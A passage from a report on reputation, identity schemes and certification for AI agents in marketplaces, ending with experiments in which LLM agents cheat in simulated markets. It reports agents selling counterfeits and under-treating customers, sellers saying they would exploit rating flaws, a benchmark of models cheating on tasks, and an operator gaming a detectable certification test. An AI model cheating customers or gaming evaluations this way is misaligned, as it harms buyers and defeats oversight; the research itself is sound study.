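Under ANS, ratings can attach to the domain and survive version changes, because the log links each version to the one before. If the authority finds that a new operator has taken over the domain, it must revoke the old registration, which would warn customers of the change. Sine describes a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The authority might miss such a takeover if the supplier bought the whole company that ran the agent, since the domain's registered owner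 could stay the same.

A cheat's simplest escape is to register another domain. If a domain costs $10 and the cheat sells 100 filler forecasts under it, the new name adds 10 cents to the cost of each forecast. In the earlier example, a new name had to cost $25 per forecast to deter filler.

Operators can also add a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies an organisation whatever domains it uses. Ratings could then follow the organisation from one domain to the next. But the code is optional and a cheat would leave it out, so buyers would have to treat any agent without one as a newcomer. Even then, the operator could set up a new company, so a registry would also need to record who owns it.

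### Other ways to identify an agent or its operator

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. Each ID combines a unique string with information such as the model's documentation, past incidents and links to other agents that the instance created or that created it. In one scenario, an agent sets up several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

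These IDs are better suited to investigations than to building reputations. A user can get a new ID just by opening a new chat, and can paste in the history of an old chat to continue it without linking the two IDs. An ID could list incidents involving the same user, but Chan and colleagues suggest that attaching a user identifier may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. Otherwise, an ID can be linked to a person only if the company hosting the agent keeps that link in its own database.

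In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the link between an agent and a legal person separately and call it identity binding. This link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and disclose it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigators. A reputation system might only need the intermediary to confirm that two agents have the same operator.

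Many agents now log in as their users, so a shop may be unable to tell whether the person or the software placed an order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing this with three linked tokens, small digital records that a service can verify. An identity provider, such as Google, issues the first, which describes the user. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

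A bad record can then follow the user's account, however many agents the user creates. How easily the user can escape that record depends on the identity provider. An email account may be free, but a government-backed digital identity is hard to duplicate. Naming the user or company also helps a cheated customer claim compensation. South and colleagues cite a case in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for information its chatbot had given, although the airline had denied liability.

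"Know your agent" checks extend the checks banks make on their customers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists five, which include who operates the agent and which legal person stands behind it, what the agent can and may do, and who can stop it or settle a dispute. Firms should keep monitoring the agent afterwards, because its operator may change its tools or model. A firm that catches a cheat can recognise the same legal person under a new name, but other firms learn about the cheating only if that firm shares what it found.

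Personhood credentials prove that their holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. When the holder joins a marketplace, cryptographic software creates a pseudonym for use there and proves that the pseudonym is backed by a valid credential. If the marketplace bans the holder, they cannot use the same credential to open a second account. Other services cannot link that pseudonym to the ones the holder uses with them, even with the issuer's help. The holder can also vouch for AI agents, and a service can suspend that right if the holder fails to deal with harm an agent has done.

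This resembles the one-per-person identifiers that Friedman and Resnick recommended, except that Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls access. If a marketplace accepts five issuers, a cheat can use five names, and at $6,000 for 100 filler forecasts under each name it can take $30,000. It can take more if it buys or steals other people's credentials. Companies cannot hold these credentials, so a company's agent would have to rely on an employee's, and a dishonest company could switch to another employee's credential. A cheated customer also would not know whom to sue.

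| Scheme | Cost of a new identity | Who can link it to a person | Whether a bad record follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Nothing | The hosting company, if it keeps records | Only if the ID is linked to a user |
| Agent Name Service | A domain name and a registration | Anyone, if the operator gives a legal identifier for its organisation | Across versions, but across domains only with that identifier |
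| Authenticated delegation | A new account with an identity provider | The identity provider, if it has checked who the user is | As long as the user keeps the account |
| Know-your-agent checks | A new company or another legal person willing to take part | The firm that makes the checks | Within that firm, or further if firms share findings |
| Personhood credentials | A credential from another issuer, or someone else's | Nobody, by design | Within one service, until the cheat obtains another credential |

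### Standards, pilots and commercial interests

In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. ANS was still a draft a year later. The version submitted in April to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, lapsed on 15 October 2026 because these drafts expire after six months at most. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, and has since taken on the project. Around that time, Open Source Watch described ANS as "more of a roadmap than reality".

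IETF participants also disagree about what an identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a joint session of two working groups discussed the difference between identifying software and identifying one running copy of it. Past practice has often failed to distinguish the two. A service may not need to know either, because it can verify that an agent has permission to act without learning who granted it.

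The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still consulting on agent identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project. The project would adapt existing login and permission standards so that investigators could trace an agent's actions to the people who authorised them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses.

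PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) covers an August speech by Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer. Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, and that his office planned to begin pilots in the fall. His main concern was controlling what agents can do with government data, which is a different problem from helping strangers decide whether to trade.

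Chan and colleagues cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act for a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, which a seller can do without saying who runs it. Courtney and colleagues still cite the article to support their belief that regulators are moving towards mandatory verifiable identity for agents.

Some of the strongest supporters of these schemes sell domain names. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, a domain seller that contributed to ANS, and the first author of the April draft also works there. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic communication protocol, joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs in July. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain registries. Its scheme, DNSid, also ties each agent to a domain name, and Identity Digital (2026) compares the result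 to a birth certificate.

Both companies stand to gain if every agent needs a domain. The design is still worth considering, because DNS already works on a huge scale and ANS would let any organisation run a registration authority. But companies that sell names have reason to make registration easy, while reputation works better when a new name is hard to get. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* advertises a system that makes registering an agent "as straightforward as domain registration". AI companies also have commercial interests, because an open standard would weaken the closed directories that some of them have been building.

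### Accountability and privacy

A link that lets a bad record follow someone from one market to another can also reveal much more about them than that record. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Their browsing history would show only that they had visited some airline websites. If several services could connect the agent's requests, they might work out the person's medical condition, their budget and their plan to leave their job.

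Chan and colleagues warn that companies could use agent IDs to track people, much as they use cookies, and that governments could force hosting companies to identify users. Services might also rank users and wrongly turn some away. Delegation creates a similar risk because the identity provider handles every login, so it can see which services a person's agents use. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user. This would protect privacy but stop services from combining their records of a user who cheats.

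Evidence from online comments suggests that people may behave better under a lasting pseudonym than under their real name. Moore (2021), in *Online anonymity*, describes a study of 45 million comments on *Huffington Post* news articles between January 2013 and February 2015. At first, people could create as many usernames as they liked. The site then made them verify their accounts through Facebook but let them keep a pseudonym, so a banned user needed another Facebook account to return. Finally, it moved comments to Facebook's system, where most people's names were visible.

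Swearing fell significantly after the first change, even among users who had commented before it. The researchers also measured the quality of reasoning by counting features such as long words and words like "because" and "perhaps". Comments scored highest under lasting pseudonyms, lower under real names and lowest under disposable names. Moore does not know why, but people under lasting pseudonyms may have cared about their standing with other commenters, and written differently once their Facebook friends could see what they said.

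The comparison is imperfect because the whole site changed at once, so other events may have affected the comments. The last change also altered the audience as well as the names. Word counts are a crude measure of quality, and writing a comment is different from delivering a forecast. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that accountability requires public names. The comments were best when the site could identify users and make bans hard to escape, while other readers saw only a pseudonym.

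Stricter identity checks also exclude honest people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. People can also lose their credentials. A stolen phone could shut someone out of essential services if replacement is difficult, but if it is too easy, a cheat can use it to get around the limit of one credential per person.

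A marketplace could reduce these drawbacks by requiring sellers to reveal more about their identity than buyers. The grocery chain pays in advance, so it needs a lasting record of the seller, but the seller, once paid, needs to know little about the chain. Sellers could identify the company behind each agent, while individual customers could use personhood credentials to leave ratings, which would limit fake reviews without revealing who bought what. The hardest cases would be people who sell from home under their own names. An intermediary could keep their names private, but buyers would have to trust it to recognise a banned seller who came back.

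## Certificates, licences and other institutional markers

A lasting identity lets buyers look up an agent's record, but a new agent has no record yet. An institutional marker, such as a certificate, badge or licence, can partly substitute for one. A buyer who knows nothing about a new data-analysis agent may still trust the organisation that examined it.

Markers also spread the cost of checking among buyers. The sandbagging audit described earlier cost about $4,800 in human time per model, far more than a single buyer could expect to save. If 2,000 buyers rely on one such audit, it costs $2.40 each. The buyers don't need to know each other or share ratings, as long as they recognise the certificate and trust the organisation that issued it.

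### When a certificate is informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers could learn something from an applicant's degree even if the course had taught nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to get, it can be worth the effort for them and not for others. The same condition applies to agents. A marker separates reliable agents from unreliable ones if

cost to a reliable agent < its gain from the marker, and

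cost to an unreliable agent > its gain from the marker.

The second part is hard to satisfy because a cheat can gain more from a certificate than an honest newcomer can. A certificate that lets a newcomer charge the full $60 for a forecast straight away is worth as much as an established name. That is $250 to an honest newcomer who sells ten forecasts in the first quarter, and $2,500 to a cheat who sends out a hundred.

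Suppose a certifier tests agents by ordering forecasts while posing as an ordinary customer, and charges a fee for each attempt. Good agents pass 90 per cent of the time, while cheats, who send everyone filler, pass 2 per cent of the time. At $100 an attempt, an honest operator can expect to pay $111 for a certificate and a cheat $5,000, so only honest operators apply. Any fee between $50 and $225 has the same effect.

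If operators can tell when the examination is taking place, a cheat can use a good model for the day, pass as often as an honest agent, and then go back to selling filler. At $100 an attempt, both kinds of operator apply, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. Raising the fee to between $225 and $2,250 makes matters worse, because cheats still find the certificate worth buying but honest newcomers do not. With these figures, if cheats pass more than 9 per cent of the time, no fee will deter them and still attract honest newcomers.

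If newcomers pay $225 for each attempt at an examination, their fees could cover a few trial jobs but not a $4,800 audit, so a marketplace or its buyers would have to pay the rest. The certifier also has to withdraw certificates from agents that later start cheating, and recognise their operators if they reapply under another name.

### The law merchant

Some markers don't test skill and show only that a trader has settled past disputes. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled such a system on the "law merchant", the commercial code applied in medieval Europe by private judges who had little power over merchants from distant places.

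In the model, each trader meets a stranger every period and never meets the same one twice. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more, for example 7, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, they earn nothing. When traders know nothing about each other's past, everyone cheats. The judge changes this as follows:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
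2. If both have paid for this check and both have clean records, they trade honestly. Otherwise they don't trade.
3. A trader who has been cheated can complain, at some cost, but only after having paid for the check.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge orders the cheat to pay compensation.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse, since nobody can force payment.
6. The judge records unpaid judgments permanently and reports them to future partners who ask.

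The compensation has to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but not so large that the cheat would rather leave the market than pay. In symbols,

(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ payment ≥ α − 1,

where Q is the price of a check, δ is the discount factor and α is what a cheat earns from an honest partner. The victim must also receive enough to cover the cost of complaining.

In one of the paper's examples, an honest deal earns a trader 1, a check costs a third of that, a complaint costs 3, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. A cheat earns 7 instead of 1, so the judge orders a payment of 6. The victim receives 3, which just covers the complaint. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat's future trade is worth (2/3) × 9 = 6, just enough to make paying worthwhile.

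Traders can therefore be honest with strangers without knowing everyone's history, because they need only one fact about each partner and can get it from one place. Many would otherwise skip the check, since punishing a cheat mainly protects other people. Milgrom and colleagues' system gives them a selfish reason to pay for it, because a trader who has not paid can neither complain nor find an honest partner. If everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats, and the checks are the only cost.

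A dishonest judge might threaten to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders will refuse if they expect one bribe to lead to endless further demands. In the example above, this requires slightly more patience, with a discount factor of about 0.91. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real judgment. An operator who pays a certifier to pass a bad agent creates much the same problem.

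Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) dispute this history in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, finding that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs are poor evidence that such a system works without a state behind it, although the model's logic doesn't depend on the history. The model also assumes that a trader with an unpaid judgment cannot return under another name.

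### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust, using about half a million popular sites. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed. The software also scanned for spyware after installing the programs that sites offered.

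| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal remained a bad sign when Edelman allowed for the popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads. Sites with a BBBOnLine seal appeared much more trustworthy, but that result rests on three untrustworthy sites and is not statistically significant.

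TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it had not required a site to change anything as a result. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, but it had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. That is compatible with Edelman's result, because a certifier can reject that many applicants and still certify a bad group if bad sites are more eager to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict, although visitors who saw a seal probably expected protection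 from both. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later tests, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman suggests that users were slow to notice the decline, so bad sites could profit from the trust that early members had earned.

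### What eBay's badges show

eBay's badges depend on a seller's record, so they summarise a reputation instead of replacing one. Even so, they help sellers with short records most. Elfenbein compared similar sellers with and without the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's UK site. The badge had a larger effect for those sellers, in more competitive markets, and in categories where few others had one.

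*Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) uses eBay's 2009 decision to make its badge harder to earn to study how a stricter standard affects a market. In the paper's model, average quality rises among sellers both with and without the badge, even if no seller improves. Suppose sellers with quality scores of 95, 90 and 85 have a badge, and sellers with 80 and 70 do not. If the seller with 85 loses the badge, the first group's average rises from 90 to 92.5 and the second group's from 75 to about 78. A stricter standard also gives the best newcomers more to gain from entering the market, as well as poor ones, who can hide among better sellers without a badge.

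What a certificate measures also matters. The American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026) describes eBay's concern that a courier strike could cost a careful seller its badge, because the original version relied heavily on buyers' feedback. eBay redesigned the badge to rely less on it. A certifier of forecasting agents would face the same problem if a wet summer spoiled careful agents' forecasts, and it could judge them more fairly by comparing each agent with others that forecast the same quarter.

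### Certificates and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up had raised $15 million to combine certification, audits and insurance. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certificate has more than 50 requirements and covers risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while a separate auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman, the first of these auditors, says the tests use thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.

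Other organisations have begun to support the scheme. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of technology providers. The standards organisation BSI also offers the certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained the first insurance policy based on the certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. None of this shows whether certified agents behave better than others. Finding out would require a comparison like Edelman's, and the scheme is probably too new for one.

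A certifier has more reason to be strict if it also insures the agents it passes. Suppose it can earn $10,000 by passing an agent that has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. If it only issues certificates, it keeps the fee whatever happens. If it also insures the full damage, its expected payout is $50,000, so it should fail the agent or charge much more. But if the policy pays at most $100,000, the expected payout is only $5,000, and passing the agent is profitable again. Insurance also gives the certifier no reason to prevent harm that customers don't notice, because they never claim for it.

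### Published tests of models

Buyers can also look up how the model behind an agent performs in safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and covers risks ranging from chemical weapons to loss of control. The most relevant benchmark for buyers measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Buyers therefore cannot judge a model by its developer alone, since one Google model cheated more than twice as often as another.

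The benchmark averages 25 scenarios, so the rate on a particular job, such as a sales forecast, could be much higher or lower.

A model's test result may not apply to an agent built on it, because the operator adds its own instructions, tools and memory. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies can also retrain a model for their own purposes, and that filters further change its output. If the data-analysis agent favours a drinks company because its operator told it to, the model's score will not reflect this. The score is useful mainly as a starting point, when the operator has disclosed which model it uses and the buyer can verify this. Testing the finished agent is more informative, but each product needs its own test.

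### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings, which were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies issuing debt paid the agencies rating it. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that it would lose money on insurance if it were lax. The agent's vendor also chooses the auditor and decides which agent and tools the audit covers, so auditors have a reason to be quick and lenient.

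A certifier may stay strict to protect its reputation, by the same reasoning Klein and Leffler applied to sellers. Suppose a certifier earns $100,000 a year from good agents and could earn another $50,000 a year by passing bad ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future income it would earn by staying honest is worth $900,000. If buyers notice the bad agents within a year and abandon the certifier, it loses that income for a gain of $50,000. If they take eleven years, being lax pays better. A new certifier with few clients has less to lose, and its auditors may also be new to the work. Sensiba received provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 while a trial audit to assess its work was still under way.

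Organisations that evaluate AI models face similar pressures even when nobody pays for a particular result. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of the non-profit's revenue in 2025 came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. Transluce received no revenue from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

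Transluce designed the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 overlooks pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. However, an evaluator without equity may still go easy on the company in order to be invited back, because the company controls access to its models.

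Gray Swan publishes its results for free, but it has conflicts of interest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as an AI security company, so it may benefit when buyers worry about unsafe models. Its tracker also lists a result for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that it rates some of its own work. Buyers could avoid such conflicts by funding a certifier themselves, but each would prefer that the others pay.

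### How long a certificate stays accurate

AIUC-1 requires a full audit each year and technical tests each quarter. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance each month of changing enough to alter its test result. The chance that its last result still holds is 73 per cent after three months and 28 per cent after a year. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and the model versions tested.

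Testing more often costs more, and an operator can still change the agent the day after a test. A certificate could instead lapse whenever the agent changes, as Hu and colleagues propose for reputations, but this would discourage operators from fixing faults, since they would have to pay for another test after each repair. A certifier could reduce this problem by repeating only the tests whose results the change might affect.

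### Small operators and licences

If certification costs $8,000 a year whatever the operator's size, a newcomer that sells 40 forecasts a year pays $200 per forecast, more than three times the price of a forecast. An operator that sells 100,000 pays eight cents per forecast. A small operator can do without the certificate while few others have one, but once most established agents are certified, buyers may take a missing certificate as a warning.

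A licence goes further because agents without one cannot legally do the work. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something like the licences that human professionals hold. They leave open whether public or private bodies should run the system. There is a good case for licensing where a bad agent could harm people other than its customers. For ordinary purchases, requiring a licence stops buyers from choosing an unproven agent at a lower price.

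Licences also make passing the examination more valuable to cheats. If unlicensed newcomers cannot sell at all, a licence in the forecast example is worth $400 after costs to the honest newcomer and $6,000 to the cheat. If cheats then pass more than 6 per cent of the time, no fee can deter them without also deterring honest newcomers. The limit for a voluntary certificate is 9 per cent.

A more limited certificate can be cheaper and still useful. Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, studied a large online marketplace that tried a new tier of badge that was easier to earn than the top one and depended less on a seller's history. For agents, a certifier could limit holders of a basic certificate to 20 jobs in the first quarter. The honest newcomer would lose nothing, because it sells only ten forecasts. The cheat would gain $500 instead of $2,500, so a suitable fee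 could deter it even if it had a 45 per cent chance of passing the examination. Applying under many names wouldn't help, because each certificate would cost the cheat more than it earned.

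## How language-model agents behave when they are rated

The theory behind ratings assumes that buyers and sellers work out what is best for them. Language-model agents often don't, and may be honest when cheating would be more profitable or keep going back to a seller that has cheated them. Several research groups have therefore put such agents into simulated markets and games, shown them records of each other's conduct and counted how often they cheat. The records sustained cooperation in some experiments and made little difference in others. In one market, agents did worse with a public score than without it.

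### What sellers say they would do, and what they do

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market where ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Each seller decides what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's counts of good and bad ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying.

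A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Some markets had only ratings, while in others sellers could also attach a warranty to an item. The seller put up $8 to back a claim of high quality, and the buyer received it if the item turned out to be low quality. Challenging the seller cost the buyer $1.

| Sale | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
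|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high under warranty, buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

In every round of the ratings-only markets, the researchers also interviewed each seller. They described a weakness in the rating system and asked whether the seller would exploit it. They kept the interviews out of the sellers' memories so the questions would not influence later trading.

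| Situation in the question | Answers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| This is the last round, and the seller's reputation is about to disappear | 100% |
| The seller has many bad reviews and can return under a new identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers have no history to check | 43.4% |
| The seller could cut its prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Bad ratings take some time to appear | 16.2% |

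These answers are weaker evidence of planned cheating than they look, because most of the situations were imaginary. In the question about a new identity, every seller read that it had committed fraud and collected bad reviews, whether or not it had. The question about prices included an option sellers did not have, since the market set all prices.

The sellers acted more mildly than they had said they would. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, although they could do so only from a certain round onwards. In the runs that Lei and colleagues later compared with warranties, the ten sellers together made 10 to 13 low-quality items a round after the first round, including those they advertised honestly, and at least 13 high-quality items in every round. All of them had said they would switch entirely to low quality, but they didn't, even though they knew from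 the prompt which round was the last.

It is less clear how many counterfeits (low-quality items sold as high quality) they sold. Lei and colleagues report 131.6 counterfeit listings per run alongside the interviews but 45.8 in the comparison with warranties, and do not explain the difference. Both figures are far below the 900 per run that ten purely selfish sellers would have listed by cheating as much as possible. Each seller could spend $18 a round, enough to earn $54 from nine counterfeits or $16 from four honest high-quality items.

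### When buyers don't punish cheats

Selfish sellers would have cheated that much because bad ratings did not reduce their earnings. Buyers had plenty of money and bought every item on offer, whatever the seller's record. Prices were fixed, so a seller with a terrible reputation earned as much per item as one with a perfect reputation. The prompt did tell sellers that a higher rating might attract more buyers, which may have kept some of them honest. But every market in the experiment had ratings, so the results cannot show how much cheating the ratings prevented.

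*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies customers who can go elsewhere. Its market resembles car repair, where the customer depends on the mechanic's diagnosis. Four experts compete for four customers over 16 rounds, all running on GPT-5.1. Half of the customers' problems are big and half small. A thorough treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either kind, while a basic one costs $2 and solves only small problems. A solution is worth $10 to the customer. A dishonest expert can give the basic treatment to a customer with a big problem and still charge the higher price.

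In 15 markets, experts kept the same label throughout, so customers could remember who had treated them badly. In the other 15, the researchers shuffled the labels after each round. Customers never shared their experiences, so any reputation was private.

Experts told to maximise only their own payoff gave the basic treatment to essentially every customer with a big problem, whether or not the experts had lasting labels. Customers chose mainly on price and kept returning. Over 16 rounds, the four customers together earned $55 when they could recognise the experts and $160 when they could not. The $55 was about half of the $102 they would have made by staying out of the market. Most of the gap between the two versions remains unexplained, because cheating was equally common in both and the average price differed by only 16 cents, so the gap may not mean that reputation harmed customers.

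Removing the sentence about maximising payoff reversed the result. With no stated objective, experts with lasting labels under-treated 87 per cent of customers with big problems, compared with almost 100 per cent when they were anonymous. Customers' earnings rose from $103 to $184. Lasting labels also helped in the human experiment that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, where under-treatment fell from 73 to 64 per cent and overcharging from 79 to 62 per cent.

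Everyone in these markets knew that the game would end after round 16, which in theory makes reputation worthless. Customers expect cheating in the last round whatever the expert does before it, so an expert has no reputation to protect in round 15. The same reasoning then applies to round 14, and so on back to the start. The GPT-5.1 customers bought when the price was low enough, rather than reasoning backward from the last round.

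### A public score that added little

Public records have had mixed results too. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a barter market with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent makes one of three goods, which lowers its utility by 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumes, so it has to trade. It can also cheat by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. Agents are prompted to maximise their own utility, with no obligation to cooperate.

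Agents trade only with a fixed group of neighbours, usually seven to nine. They remember how each partner has behaved, can refuse any trade and can warn the whole market about a cheat. This basic market ran for 200 rounds, and seven other versions each added a rule. In every version, attackers who always cheat joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, and made up almost half of the agents by the end.

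| Version | Rounds 1–50, before any attack | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator | 359 | 1556 |
| Public score, and agents can change neighbours | 339 | 1352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1130 |
| Public score | 283 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

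The figures are the average utility of an honest agent. The public score is the weighted average described earlier, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest trade. It starts at 1, the maximum, so an attacker has to cheat seven times before its score drops below 0.5. Under the beta formula, the score would have started at 0.5 and fallen to 0.33 after the attacker cheated once.

The market with a public score was already 35 points behind before any attacker arrived, so any help the generous starting score gave the attackers cannot explain the whole final gap of 104 points.

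Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so even that early gap may be chance. In a later test, they had a language model control the attackers in the mediated market to make them more harmful. The first attempt instead raised honest agents' utility from 1556 to 1773, which they attribute to the extra trade the attackers provided. Since a change meant to do damage added 217 points, a gap of 104 is weak evidence that public scores do harm. But the score did not visibly help agents who could already remember their partners and warn each other.

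*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a modest benefit from public records in a much larger set of games. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows the average results on a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

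| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent history on display | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the history of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The histories covered the last three rounds, and after each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Tewolde and colleagues proved that this is enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation, though mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. Players could not choose or refuse their partners, and they could punish a cheat only by cheating it in return, which then appeared in their own history. The longer record could have helped others tell punishment from greed, but the models did no better with it.

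When a partner had cheated in the previous round, the models cheated it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which is the opposite of newcomer dues. Timing may explain part of this difference. All the players started together, so partners lacked a history only in the first round, and the models may have become less trusting as the game went on.

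### Guarantees that don't rely on a record

Warranties reduced cheating more reliably. In Lei and colleagues' shop, they cut counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and buyers' gains rose from $776 to $1,485, because sellers made many more high-quality items.

A warranty should work, given these payoffs. If buyers challenge a counterfeit with probability p, it earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality sale. Cheating therefore earns less than honesty when p is above one in four. A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging, so it should always challenge.

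Yet the sellers may never have lost a stake. With warranties, they sold an average of 364.6 honest high-quality items, 83.0 honest low-quality ones and 14.0 counterfeits. If they kept the full $6 on every counterfeit, their profit would be

364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 + 14.0 × 6 = 1,625.4,

which is exactly the reported total. The buyers' gains match the same assumption. Unless the totals leave out penalties, sellers must have sold the remaining counterfeits without a warranty or buyers must have failed to challenge them. Because buyers bought everything, a seller could always leave out the warranty and cheat safely. The threat described in the prompt therefore seems to have changed the sellers' behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. A more calculating model might have noticed the gap.

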